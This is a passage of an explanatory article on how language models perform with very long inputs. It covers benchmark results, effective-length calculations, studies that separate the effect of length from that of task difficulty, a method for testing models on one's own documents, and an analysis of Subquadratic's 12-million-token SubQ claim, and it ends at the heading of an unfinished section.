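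In the same results, the version of Qwen3.5-35B that reasons at length before answering scored 78.3 on GraphWalks at 128,000 tokens. The base version, which answers without that reasoning, scored 27.9, slightly below what an empty reply would earn. The two versions also differ in other training, but the 50-point gap shows why a long-context score means little unless the reasoning setting is reported with it. On MRCR, the reasoning version scored 0 at every length, including 8,000 tokens, where its recall was 98.2%. Because it failed completely even at that short length, the cause is probably the form of its answers rather than the length of the context.

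### Scores near a million tokens

The eight-needle version of MRCR v2 has become the usual comparison between leading models. These are scores from 2026 at or near a million tokens:

| Model | Length of input | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0 |
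| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3 |

The first three figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of the field in March, and the next two from the software vendor CodingFleet. The last two are OpenAI's own, and each is the model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses a lower setting may get lower scores. Small differences in the table mean little, because the other five figures may rest on different settings and a given score is harder to achieve at exactly a million tokens than as an average over a band that starts at 512,000.

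Large differences between models' scores matter. Of the models available in March with a million-token window, one picked the right passage three times out of four, while another did so about twice as often as chance. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to solving the task, scoring 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Dilution, positional encoding and near-identical distractors may affect attention in principle, but they no longer stop the best model from telling eight similar passages apart in a text of this length.

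Progress has not been steady, however. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6, although both have a window of a million tokens. The drop may reflect a change in training, in test settings or in both. Whatever the cause, repeating the tests before moving to a newer version is a sensible precaution for anyone whose system depends on long documents, because window size does not predict such a drop.

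### Answers that are nowhere in the text

In every test so far, the model can copy the answer, or at least the names in it, once it has found the right places in the text. LEAPS (October 2026) separates this kind of recall from two other abilities.

The first kind of test is state tracking, where the text describes a long series of changes and the question is about the result. In one task there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls under them, and the text lists many swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one table end up. Only about one swap in a hundred involves that table, but the model has to catch every one of those. If it handles each relevant swap correctly 99% of the time, it will get 100 of them all right only 37% of the time.

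The second is pattern learning, where the model must predict something new from many observations. For example, it might read hundreds of games by one chess player and then predict that player's move in a position the player has never faced. More text should help here because it contains more evidence.

Yen and colleagues tested 30 models with six tasks of each kind. Because the tasks use different scales, they converted the scores into standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths. Here are three commercial models, all at medium reasoning effort, and a naive guess that ignores most of the text:

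| Standard deviations from average | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking: GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| State tracking: Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| State tracking: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| State tracking: naive guess | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Pattern learning: GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
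| Pattern learning: Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pattern learning: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Pattern learning: naive guess | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

Recall barely changed with length for most of the stronger models, but state tracking got steadily worse. The three models performed almost equally at 8,000 tokens but very differently at 128,000, so a test on short text would not have revealed this difference. The naive guess also got worse with length, but by much less.

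A few models first got better at pattern learning with longer contexts, as they should with more evidence, and then got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, did best at 64,000 tokens. Most models gained nothing from the extra observations.

At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models still scored nearly perfectly on recall, but they were often no better than the naive guess at tracking cups, piles of coins and orders in a market. With 50 questions per task, a single score can easily be off by several points, though that is too small an error to make a good result look like guessing.

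The weakness at state tracking is unsurprising given how attention works. Attention is good at looking things up, and its weighted average is a natural way to combine facts whose order doesn't matter. Yen and colleagues found that models did much better with the coins when nearly all the changes added or removed a coin, which can be totalled in any order, than when nearly all of them swapped two piles. At short lengths, the swaps lowered scores by as much as half. A recurrent design should have an advantage here because the state it has to remember never grows, just as parity needs only a single bit. But Kimi Linear, which uses recurrent layers for three quarters of its depth, did no better than similar models. It also did equally well when the market orders were listed backwards, which suggests that it wasn't following them step by step either.

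Having the models write out their steps often didn't help. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B was worse than the base version at both state tracking and pattern learning. In one example with the cups, a Qwen model worked through the swaps one at a time, possibly on the wrong table, and had reached number 817 when it hit its limit of about 16,000 tokens. Doubling the limit hardly helped. In a market-forecasting task, GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two of the examples that the answer was always the last number in the list, and it did not use the rest of the 128,000-token input.

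These failures are limited evidence, for two reasons. First, Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, and a short program could easily track the cups. A program could also track a ledger, but not a long negotiation in prose. Second, the researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may do much better. The results do show that a model can be nearly perfect at recall and still fail to keep track of what the text as a whole implies.

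### Why a curve says more than one score

Huang and colleagues tested 26 models in *ATLAS* (May 2026) at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to about a million. They used MRCR, GraphWalks and a counting test, along with more practical tasks such as answering questions, understanding code and remembering long conversations. Two models with the same score at 128,000 tokens can be at very different points in their decline. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.4 up to 128,000 tokens (73.7 to 73.4), but lower up to a million (58.2 to 63.2).

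To condense a curve into one number, Huang and colleagues take the area under it. With scores s₀ to sₙ at lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ, this is

$$\frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}$$

The score gives more weight to wider ranges of input length. When it covers inputs up to a million tokens, the range from 512,000 to a million accounts for half the weight, and everything up to 128,000 accounts for only 12%. The score is therefore closer to a measure of performance on very long inputs than to an average over typical use.

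The two published scores can be turned into a more useful one. On eight-needle MRCR, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, scored 85.0 up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 up to a million. Taking out the first stretch leaves an average of

$$\frac{1016\times 49.7-120\times 85.0}{896}\approx 45$$

between 128,000 and a million tokens, where the other numbers are the widths of the stretches in thousands of tokens. Someone who plans to fill the window should expect something near 45, not 85.

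For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives 42, but the likely cause is different. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, that model's window was 256,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's window, so at a million tokens GPT-5.2 got about a quarter of the text and could not have found a passage that had been removed. They present its fall from fourth place to eighth as a case of steep degradation, but much of the fall probably comes from the missing text. They acknowledge elsewhere that sudden drops beyond 128,000 tokens can come from inputs that don't fit in the window.

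The shape of the score curve helps to distinguish a limit in the model's ability to read from a problem with the context window or the provider's software. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost between 5 and 15 points from 128,000 tokens to a million, with no sudden drop. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000 and then hardly changed. A drop that sharp between two neighbouring lengths is a good reason to check the window or the software first.

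Plotting a separate curve for each ability is better still. GLM-5 lost 81% of its question-answering score when the range grew to a million tokens, but nothing on learning to classify from examples. Up to 128,000 tokens, Kimi-K2.6 ranked 18th on the three synthetic tests and sixth on the practical ones, while GPT-5.2 ranked third on the synthetic tests and 12th on the practical ones. MRCR and GraphWalks are convenient to run, but their results aren't enough to determine which model is best for a real job.

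Kimi Linear's scores show how misleading a single test can be. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, it scored 63 on the synthetic tests, twice as much as Qwen3-30B, which has a similar number of active parameters. On realistic questions about long documents, it scored 29, the lowest of all 26 models. Although this resembles MiniMax's experience with hybrid attention, the low score may be due more to the model's small size than to linear attention, since Qwen3-30B, which has full attention, scored only 32 on the same questions.

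### Calculating an effective length

If s(L) is a model's score on a task at length L and τ is the lowest acceptable score, the effective length is

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\max\{L : s(L')\ge\tau \text{ for every tested } L'\le L\}$$

The condition on shorter lengths prevents a lucky result at one long length from counting. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, shows how much depends on the task and the standard. Yen and colleagues ran it without a long reasoning phase and got these scores:

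| Gemma 4 31B | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |
| MRCR, four needles | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

Three standards give the following effective lengths. The first is RULER's, and the second follows NoLiMa, with the score at 8,000 tokens as the baseline.

| Standard | Recall | GraphWalks | MRCR, four needles |
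|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85.6 | 128,000 or more | under 8,000 | 8,000 |
| At least 85% of the score at 8,000 | 128,000 or more | 64,000 | 8,000 |
| At least half the score at 8,000 | 128,000 or more | 128,000 or more | 128,000 or more |

Depending on the standard, one could honestly claim that this model handles 128,000 tokens or that it handles fewer than 8,000. On GraphWalks, the model fails the fixed standard at every length, but its score hardly changes up to 32,000 tokens, so over that range the problem is the task, not the length. A GraphWalks score of 42.7 meets the loosest standard, even though it is not far above the 29 that an empty answer seems to earn.

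For a real job, the standard should come from the cost of a mistake. If a report depends on k separate lookups and all of them have to be right with probability P, each lookup has to succeed with probability

$$P^{1/k}$$

provided that the errors are independent. For 20 lookups and a 95% chance of a report without errors, that is 99.74%. Gemma's recall meets this standard up to 32,000 tokens. At 64,000, its score of 99.6% gives a faultless report only 92% of the time, and at 128,000 the chance is 83%. Even on the task where the model looks perfect, its effective length for this job is a quarter of the longest length tested. Differences of a few tenths of a point can be due to chance, so anyone with a standard this strict needs thousands of test questions to apply it.

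## Separating the effect of length from the effect of a harder task

In most of the tests so far, a longer text also meant a harder task. A GraphWalks prompt of 128,000 tokens describes a much larger network than an 8,000-token prompt does, and a longer list of search results contains more passages that look right. A score that falls with length therefore doesn't prove that length itself causes the drop. For someone preparing documents for a model, it makes sense to remove every unnecessary page if length itself is harmful, but if the harm comes from passages that a model could mistake for the answer, such as old drafts, it makes more sense to remove those and leave the rest.

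### Changing only the padding

Researchers isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and its evidence fixed and changing only the padding, the irrelevant text around them. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) does this with true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. In one example, the text states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The model has to say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton.

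As the text grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000, or roughly five pages, the average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted only of copies of the two key paragraphs, which left nothing irrelevant to search through. Part of the loss came from the models failing more often to give any answer, which counted as wrong, rather than from faulty reasoning. All five models date from 2023, so the study's method is now more useful than its numbers.

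### Finding the evidence without using it

A wrong answer in such a test may mean that the model never found the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They placed the evidence first, then up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays, then the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without an error, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

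The check is imperfect because a model that can copy the evidence when told to may still overlook it when solving the problem. A remedy that Du and colleagues tried provides better support. The model first recited the evidence, then answered from the recital alone in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without padding. The model could evidently find the evidence, but the padding interfered with using it. GPT-4o gained much less from the same remedy, at most about 4 points on RULER's questions about passages.

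### Blank and hidden padding

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried padding with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral fell by at least 7% on every task and by as much as 48%. When all the spaces came first and the evidence sat next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. The distance between evidence and question therefore cannot be the only cause.

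The commercial models held up better. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. It was probably declining to answer or answering in a form that the scoring didn't recognize, so this result is poor evidence of worse reasoning.

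In the strictest version, Du and colleagues hid the padding from attention but numbered the positions as if it were there. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between them.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no padding | Points lost with 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no padding | Points lost with 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
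| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

Hidden tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution cannot explain these losses. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* disputes this with a control that they had left out. It first reproduces the MMLU result on two other small models, which lost 11 to 18 points. It then tests how often models find a four-digit code in filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, when the same filler is hidden or visible. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler, but only 48% to 54% with hidden filler.

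Hiding the filler made results worse, which should not have happened if length were the problem. The gap in positions is a more likely cause, because no training text jumps over thousands of positions from one word to the next. Blanks are also a poor control. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blanks. A long run of identical tokens is also the kind of input that rounding affects most.

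This removes much, but not all, of the evidence that length alone does harm. Finding a code requires only retrieval, while the tasks in the table also require some reasoning. *Length Is Cheap* does not test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, so the losses that Du and colleagues measured with ordinary essays at 30,000 tokens are still evidence that padding can disturb reasoning, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

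### Similar and contradictory text

The needle in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* is a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When statements in the same format replaced the neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code, rather than from codes for other words. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one.

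But if a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as current, even a perfect reader can only guess. The 32,000-token texts contained about 50 contradictory codes on average, so a guess would be right about 2% of the time. Much of the fall therefore comes from unanswerable questions rather than a weakness in the models. The practical advice to remove superseded contracts from the input or label them clearly is still good, because a model cannot otherwise determine which version applies.

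In the same experiment, the share of attention that the needle received explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the length of the text explained at most 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until that share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This fits the dilution formula, but it is only a correlation, because the experiment did not change the attention directly.

*Context Rot*, the Chroma report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, used distractors that a careful reader can rule out. The correct answer is the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gives the best writing advice from a college professor. They tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. The Claude models tended to decline to answer when uncertain, while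 the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers decide to send models less text, but it published its code, which makes the results easier to check.

Filler can hurt performance even when its topic is unrelated to the question. Levy and colleagues found that passages from unrelated books hurt most models more than paragraphs from the same kind of puzzle did. They had excluded any paragraph that named the people in the question, so none of the similar paragraphs could be mistaken for evidence. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better with shuffled sentences from essays as filler than with the intact essays. The researchers had expected the opposite and could not explain the result.

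Other researchers have varied difficulty and length separately. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and makes them harder. Leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on several of the easy versions, but their scores dropped sharply as the difficulty rose. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) keeps the number of items to process fixed and lengthens the prompt with filler. More than doubling the length this way left the success rate about the same. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) also found no general effect of padding, though some models did badly with one kind of padding and not with others.

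### Shorter reasoning after a long text

Padding can also change how much reasoning a model does on a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Score alone (%) | Score after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
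|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models wrote less reasoning after the plays, and all five scored lower, although a drop as small as Gemini's could easily be chance. A closer look at Qwen3-32B showed that it reached its first candidate answer after only slightly less reasoning than usual, but wrote much less afterward, when it would normally check its work.

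To test whether the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost finished, cut off its last 64 tokens and let the model continue. Without padding, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of padding in front of the same reasoning, it did so 46% of the time, and it wrote "wait" about half as often. Only the padding differed, so this is good evidence that the padding caused the change.

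The habit of reasoning less when the prompt is padded seems to begin in post-training, when developers teach a text predictor to follow instructions and to reason. Rodionov and colleagues further trained a small model on examples padded with irrelevant text. It then reasoned at nearly full length after 32,000 tokens of padding, but its score on an easier mathematics test still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. When they inserted an instruction to check everything again, Gemma's score rose only from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% once they removed the plays. Shorter reasoning thus accounts for some of the harm, but padding also seems to make checking less effective.

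### Larger tests with looser controls

The largest study of document question answering does not control for difficulty, but its questions are closer to office work. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models using 172 billion tokens. A program generated the documents from a database, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some were trick questions about people or things that were not in the documents.

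Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse at the greater length, and the median fall in accuracy was 10.4 points. Nineteen of the 26 also invented answers to trap questions more often at the greater length. Llama 3.3 70B invented an answer 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000. DeepSeek V3.1 did so 6% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 8% at 128,000, so the choice of model mattered more than the length.

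Longer inputs in this study contained more documents, and some questions required combining several of them. Comparing these with questions about a single document gives a rough idea of how much the combining matters. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions, but from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combined documents. A question about one document needs no more evidence in a longer text, so the 11-point loss is closer to the effect of length and distractors. Much of the extra loss on the other questions probably comes from having more to combine.

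*Context Rot* includes a similar comparison with 306 questions about a user's earlier chats. Every model did better when given only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) than when given the whole history (about 113,000 tokens). But the whole history also contained distractors. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing, although they were in the text.

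Hong and colleagues also asked models to copy between 25 and 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them. They scored errors relative to the length of the text, so a constant error rate per word would have given the same score at every length. Scores fell as the text grew for every model family, so the error rate rose. But the output grew with the input, and few real documents consist almost entirely of one repeated word, so the result is better evidence about copying than about reading.

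Two small studies from early 2026 provide weaker evidence than their conclusions suggest. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 200 questions per task, with texts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% when the answer was in one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% when it required facts from several. But they kept only a 256-token extract around each answer, which may have left out some of the other facts. A model given only that extract could often guess the answer, and each added passage made guessing harder.

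Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, reported that Qwen2.5-7B's performance collapsed at 40% to 50% of its context window. They took their short texts from one set of questions and their long texts from another, and left every text at its natural length. Because the text and question changed whenever the length did, the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Its results do not support a general rule that models fail halfway through their context window.

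### Leading models of 2026

Much of the evidence for harm from length alone comes from small or old models. The tests with hidden padding used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest models Chroma tested date from 2025. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested more recent models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four standard tests. Average accuracy on each test changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

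The averages hid changes in both directions. The researchers asked each question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, then subtracted the variation expected from chance. On a general knowledge test, scores on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points with GPT-5.5 and 26 with GPT-5.4, while scores on other questions rose. The affected questions differed between models, so reading the questions would not have revealed which were fragile. Even ten tokens of padding, only a few invented words, had a noticeable effect. A low level of reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's instability, whereas post-training made two open models less stable.

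Moderate amounts of meaningless padding therefore do little harm to leading models on average, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general effect of length. There is better support for two other causes of falling scores, passages that could be mistaken for the answer and questions that require combining more evidence. Shorter reasoning may lower scores further on difficult problems. Unfamiliar distances matter most for models with little long-text training, and the experiments with hidden padding exaggerate their effect.

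This ranking is less certain for very long texts. Ten thousand tokens is about 1% of the window leading models now offer, and none of these padding tests included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points on ATLAS between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, though ATLAS does not hold difficulty constant. A user who plans to work at such lengths has good reason to run a separate test.

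### A test for one's own documents

A useful test needs about 200 questions and three versions of each:

1. Collect 200 real questions with known answers, along with the passages that each answer depends on. If the job requires combining passages, the questions should too.
2. For the short version, give the model only those passages and the question.
3. For the neutral version, pad the passages to the working length with ordinary prose on unrelated subjects. Avoid blanks and repeated text.
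4. For the archive version, pad to the same length with the most similar documents in the archive, after checking that none of them gives a different answer. Keep the evidence in the same places as in the neutral version.
5. Mark each reply as right, wrong or declined.
6. In a separate run, ask the model to quote the passages it needs. Quoting first can improve the answer, so it should not be part of the main test.

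The drop from the short version to the neutral one measures the effect of length, and any further drop in the archive version measures the effect of distractors. If the quotations are right but the answers are wrong, having the model answer from the quotations in a new prompt may help.

At 200,000 tokens per prompt, each long version of the test uses 40 million tokens, which costs $320 at Claude Fable 5.2's normal input price. Starting every prompt with the same padding would allow caching and cut the cost to about $11, but the test would then cover only evidence near the end of the prompt.

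Suppose accuracy falls from 90% in the short version to 80% in a long one. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}+\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}=\sqrt{0.00125}\approx 0.035$$

The fall of 0.10 is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. If length made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests. A fall from 90% to 85% would be 1.5 standard errors and could well be chance. For a fall of 3 percentage points to reach two standard errors, the test would need about 900 questions per length.

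This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because the questions are the same, a paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, is usually more sensitive. If b answers change from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the fall in standard errors is about

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 30 answers changing from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy again falls from 90% to 80%, but the drop is now 3.2 standard errors.

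It is better to keep every question, including those the model gets wrong in the short version. Dropping them would bias the test, because the remaining answers could only get worse, and ordinary variation between runs would look like harm from length. To measure that variation, the short version can be run twice and the answers that change between runs counted.

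## A worked judgement: Subquadratic's claim of a 12-million-token context

On May 5, 2026, the Miami startup Subquadratic announced a language model called SubQ. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), then the company's chief executive, wrote that the model's computation grows linearly with the length of the text. He added that at 12 million tokens it needs almost 1,000 times less attention compute than other leading models.

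Dangel called the 12 million tokens a research result. The model that customers could apply to use was SubQ 1M-Preview. Press coverage blurred the difference, and eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* said the product had a "native" 12-million-token window.

### What was public in May, and why researchers doubted it

Subquadratic published timings for up to a million tokens, two long-context scores and a coding score, but not its method for selecting tokens. Some of the numbers also conflicted. Dangel wrote that the new attention took 63% less compute, less than a threefold reduction. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), posted the same day, gives a 62.8-fold reduction at a million tokens, or 98.4% less compute.

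eWeek reported that running RULER at 128,000 tokens cost $8 with SubQ and about $2,600 with frontier models. Sparse attention can explain little of that 325-fold gap. At that length, attention accounts for about 40% of the computation in Llama 3.1 405B, so removing attention entirely would cut the total by less than half. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as a smaller model or the other providers' profit margins.

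One AI engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer or "AI Theranos", after the fraudulent blood-testing company, according to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*. In a post listed on the website backlist, Will Depue, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, asked why the company served only 12 million tokens if its computation really grew subquadratically. The reason may be innocent, because reducing the computation for attention leaves other limits in place, including the KV cache, which would take about 840 GB at 12 million tokens even in DeepSeek V3's compact format. The company's secrecy about its selection method was a better reason for doubt, because selection is the hard part.

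### Principle and cost

Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues gave more details in June in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*. Their Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) selects a small set of earlier tokens for each query, based on content, and applies ordinary attention to those. They write that it can select tokens from any position and that selecting them also takes linear time. They say that how it selects them is "outside the scope of this report".

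If that description is right, SSA can use any part of the text, so the claim holds in principle. But Subquadratic also wrote that SSA does not approximate attention, which can't be strictly true, because softmax gives every token some weight and SSA sets most of those weights to zero. If SETH is true, any such method must fail on some inputs, and only testing can show how much the skipped tokens matter in ordinary text. Lufkin and colleagues published their own subquadratic selection method in October, so outsiders can work out which inputs would make it fail, which they can't do for SSA.

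The evidence on computation is better. Ramirez and colleagues report that SSA reduces attention operations 2.1-fold at 32,000 tokens, 8-fold at 128,000 and 64.5-fold at a million. The saving roughly doubles each time the length doubles, as expected when computation grows linearly instead of quadratically. Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, also timed an earlier version of SSA. In *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) report that when the length increased eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to a million, SSA took 7.95 times as long and FlashAttention-2 took about 67 times as long. At a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds.

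If a quadratic step accounted for 2% of SSA's time at a million tokens, it would add only about a quarter to the time of the linear part at 12 million. The timings therefore make a large unexpected slowdown unlikely.

These savings apply to attention alone. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, cutting attention computation 64.5-fold would reduce the computation for the full prefill less than 6-fold at a million tokens. At 12 million tokens, a 1,000-fold cut in attention computation would reduce the total about 58-fold, which is still a very large saving.

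One of the technical report's comparisons is weaker than it looks because it counts no operations for SSA's own selection. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that at 12 million tokens, DeepSeek's indexer would need 190 times as many operations as the attention it serves. They then compare DeepSeek's total, including the indexer, with SSA's. At every length, their total for SSA equals DeepSeek's attention without the indexer. SSA's selection may need a negligible number of operations, but this comparison is not evidence of that.

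### Training length and the share of the text that is read

Ramirez and colleagues built SubQ 1.1 Small from an open model with a window of 262,000 tokens. They replaced its dense attention with SSA and used YaRN to extend the window in stages to 2 million. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports additional training on roughly a trillion tokens, most of it on sequences of a million tokens.

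A 12-million-token text is six times as long as the longest of those sequences, and about 69% of its token pairs are further apart than any pair in a 2-million-token text. This extension is large, though smaller than Llama 4 Scout's 39-fold one. Ramirez and colleagues describe the model's success at 12 million tokens as generalization they had not designed for. They also write that earlier versions reached that length through fine-tuning on multi-million-token examples and that the new version needed "less" of this. If it still had some, it may have been trained on texts longer than 2 million tokens.

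At 12 million tokens, SSA reads 0.13% of the token pairs. This is a reduction of about 770-fold, which the technical report rounds up to "nearly a 1,000x". It is consistent with each query reading a fixed number of tokens, because the 64.5-fold reduction at 1 million tokens would then grow 12-fold, to 774. A token has 6 million earlier tokens on average, and 0.13% of these is about 8,000.

So each query seems to attend to roughly 8,000 tokens, however long the text is. That is plenty for finding a clause and its exceptions. But a head can't attend to 50,000 ledger entries with one query, so to add them up the model would have to combine partial results from other tokens or layers.

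### The tests and their lengths

| Test | Length in tokens | Score (%) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 128,000 | 95.6 | May preview |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000 to 1 million | 86.2 | May preview |
| RULER | 128,000 | 99.12 | 1.1 Small |
| One needle | 1 million and 2 million | 100 | 1.1 Small |
| One needle | 6 million and 12 million | 98 | 1.1 Small |

Only the easiest test goes beyond a million tokens. Ramirez and colleagues used 50 texts at each length, so 98% means 49 out of 50. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%. One caption in the technical report gives 100% at 12 million tokens, but the text and Appen's results both give 98%. Ramirez and colleagues also mention that above about 8 million tokens, some numbers become too small for bfloat16, which causes numerical problems.

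The RULER scores are better evidence of ability, but only at 128,000 tokens. In May, the preview's accuracy on needle tasks with several competing keys fell from 96% to 83% and then 68% as the tasks got harder. The June version had largely overcome this weakness, since its average of 99.12% over 13 tasks means that no task scored below 88%.

The technical report has no section on limitations. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison of their training recipe on different designs. They also write that long-context training damaged the knowledge of earlier versions and that later training was meant to preserve it. SubQ 1.1 Small scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is good for a small model. But the report doesn't give the original model's scores, so a reader can't tell how much ability the model lost in the conversion.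 MiniMax's return to full attention suggests that multi-step reasoning is the first ability to compare.

### What Appen checked

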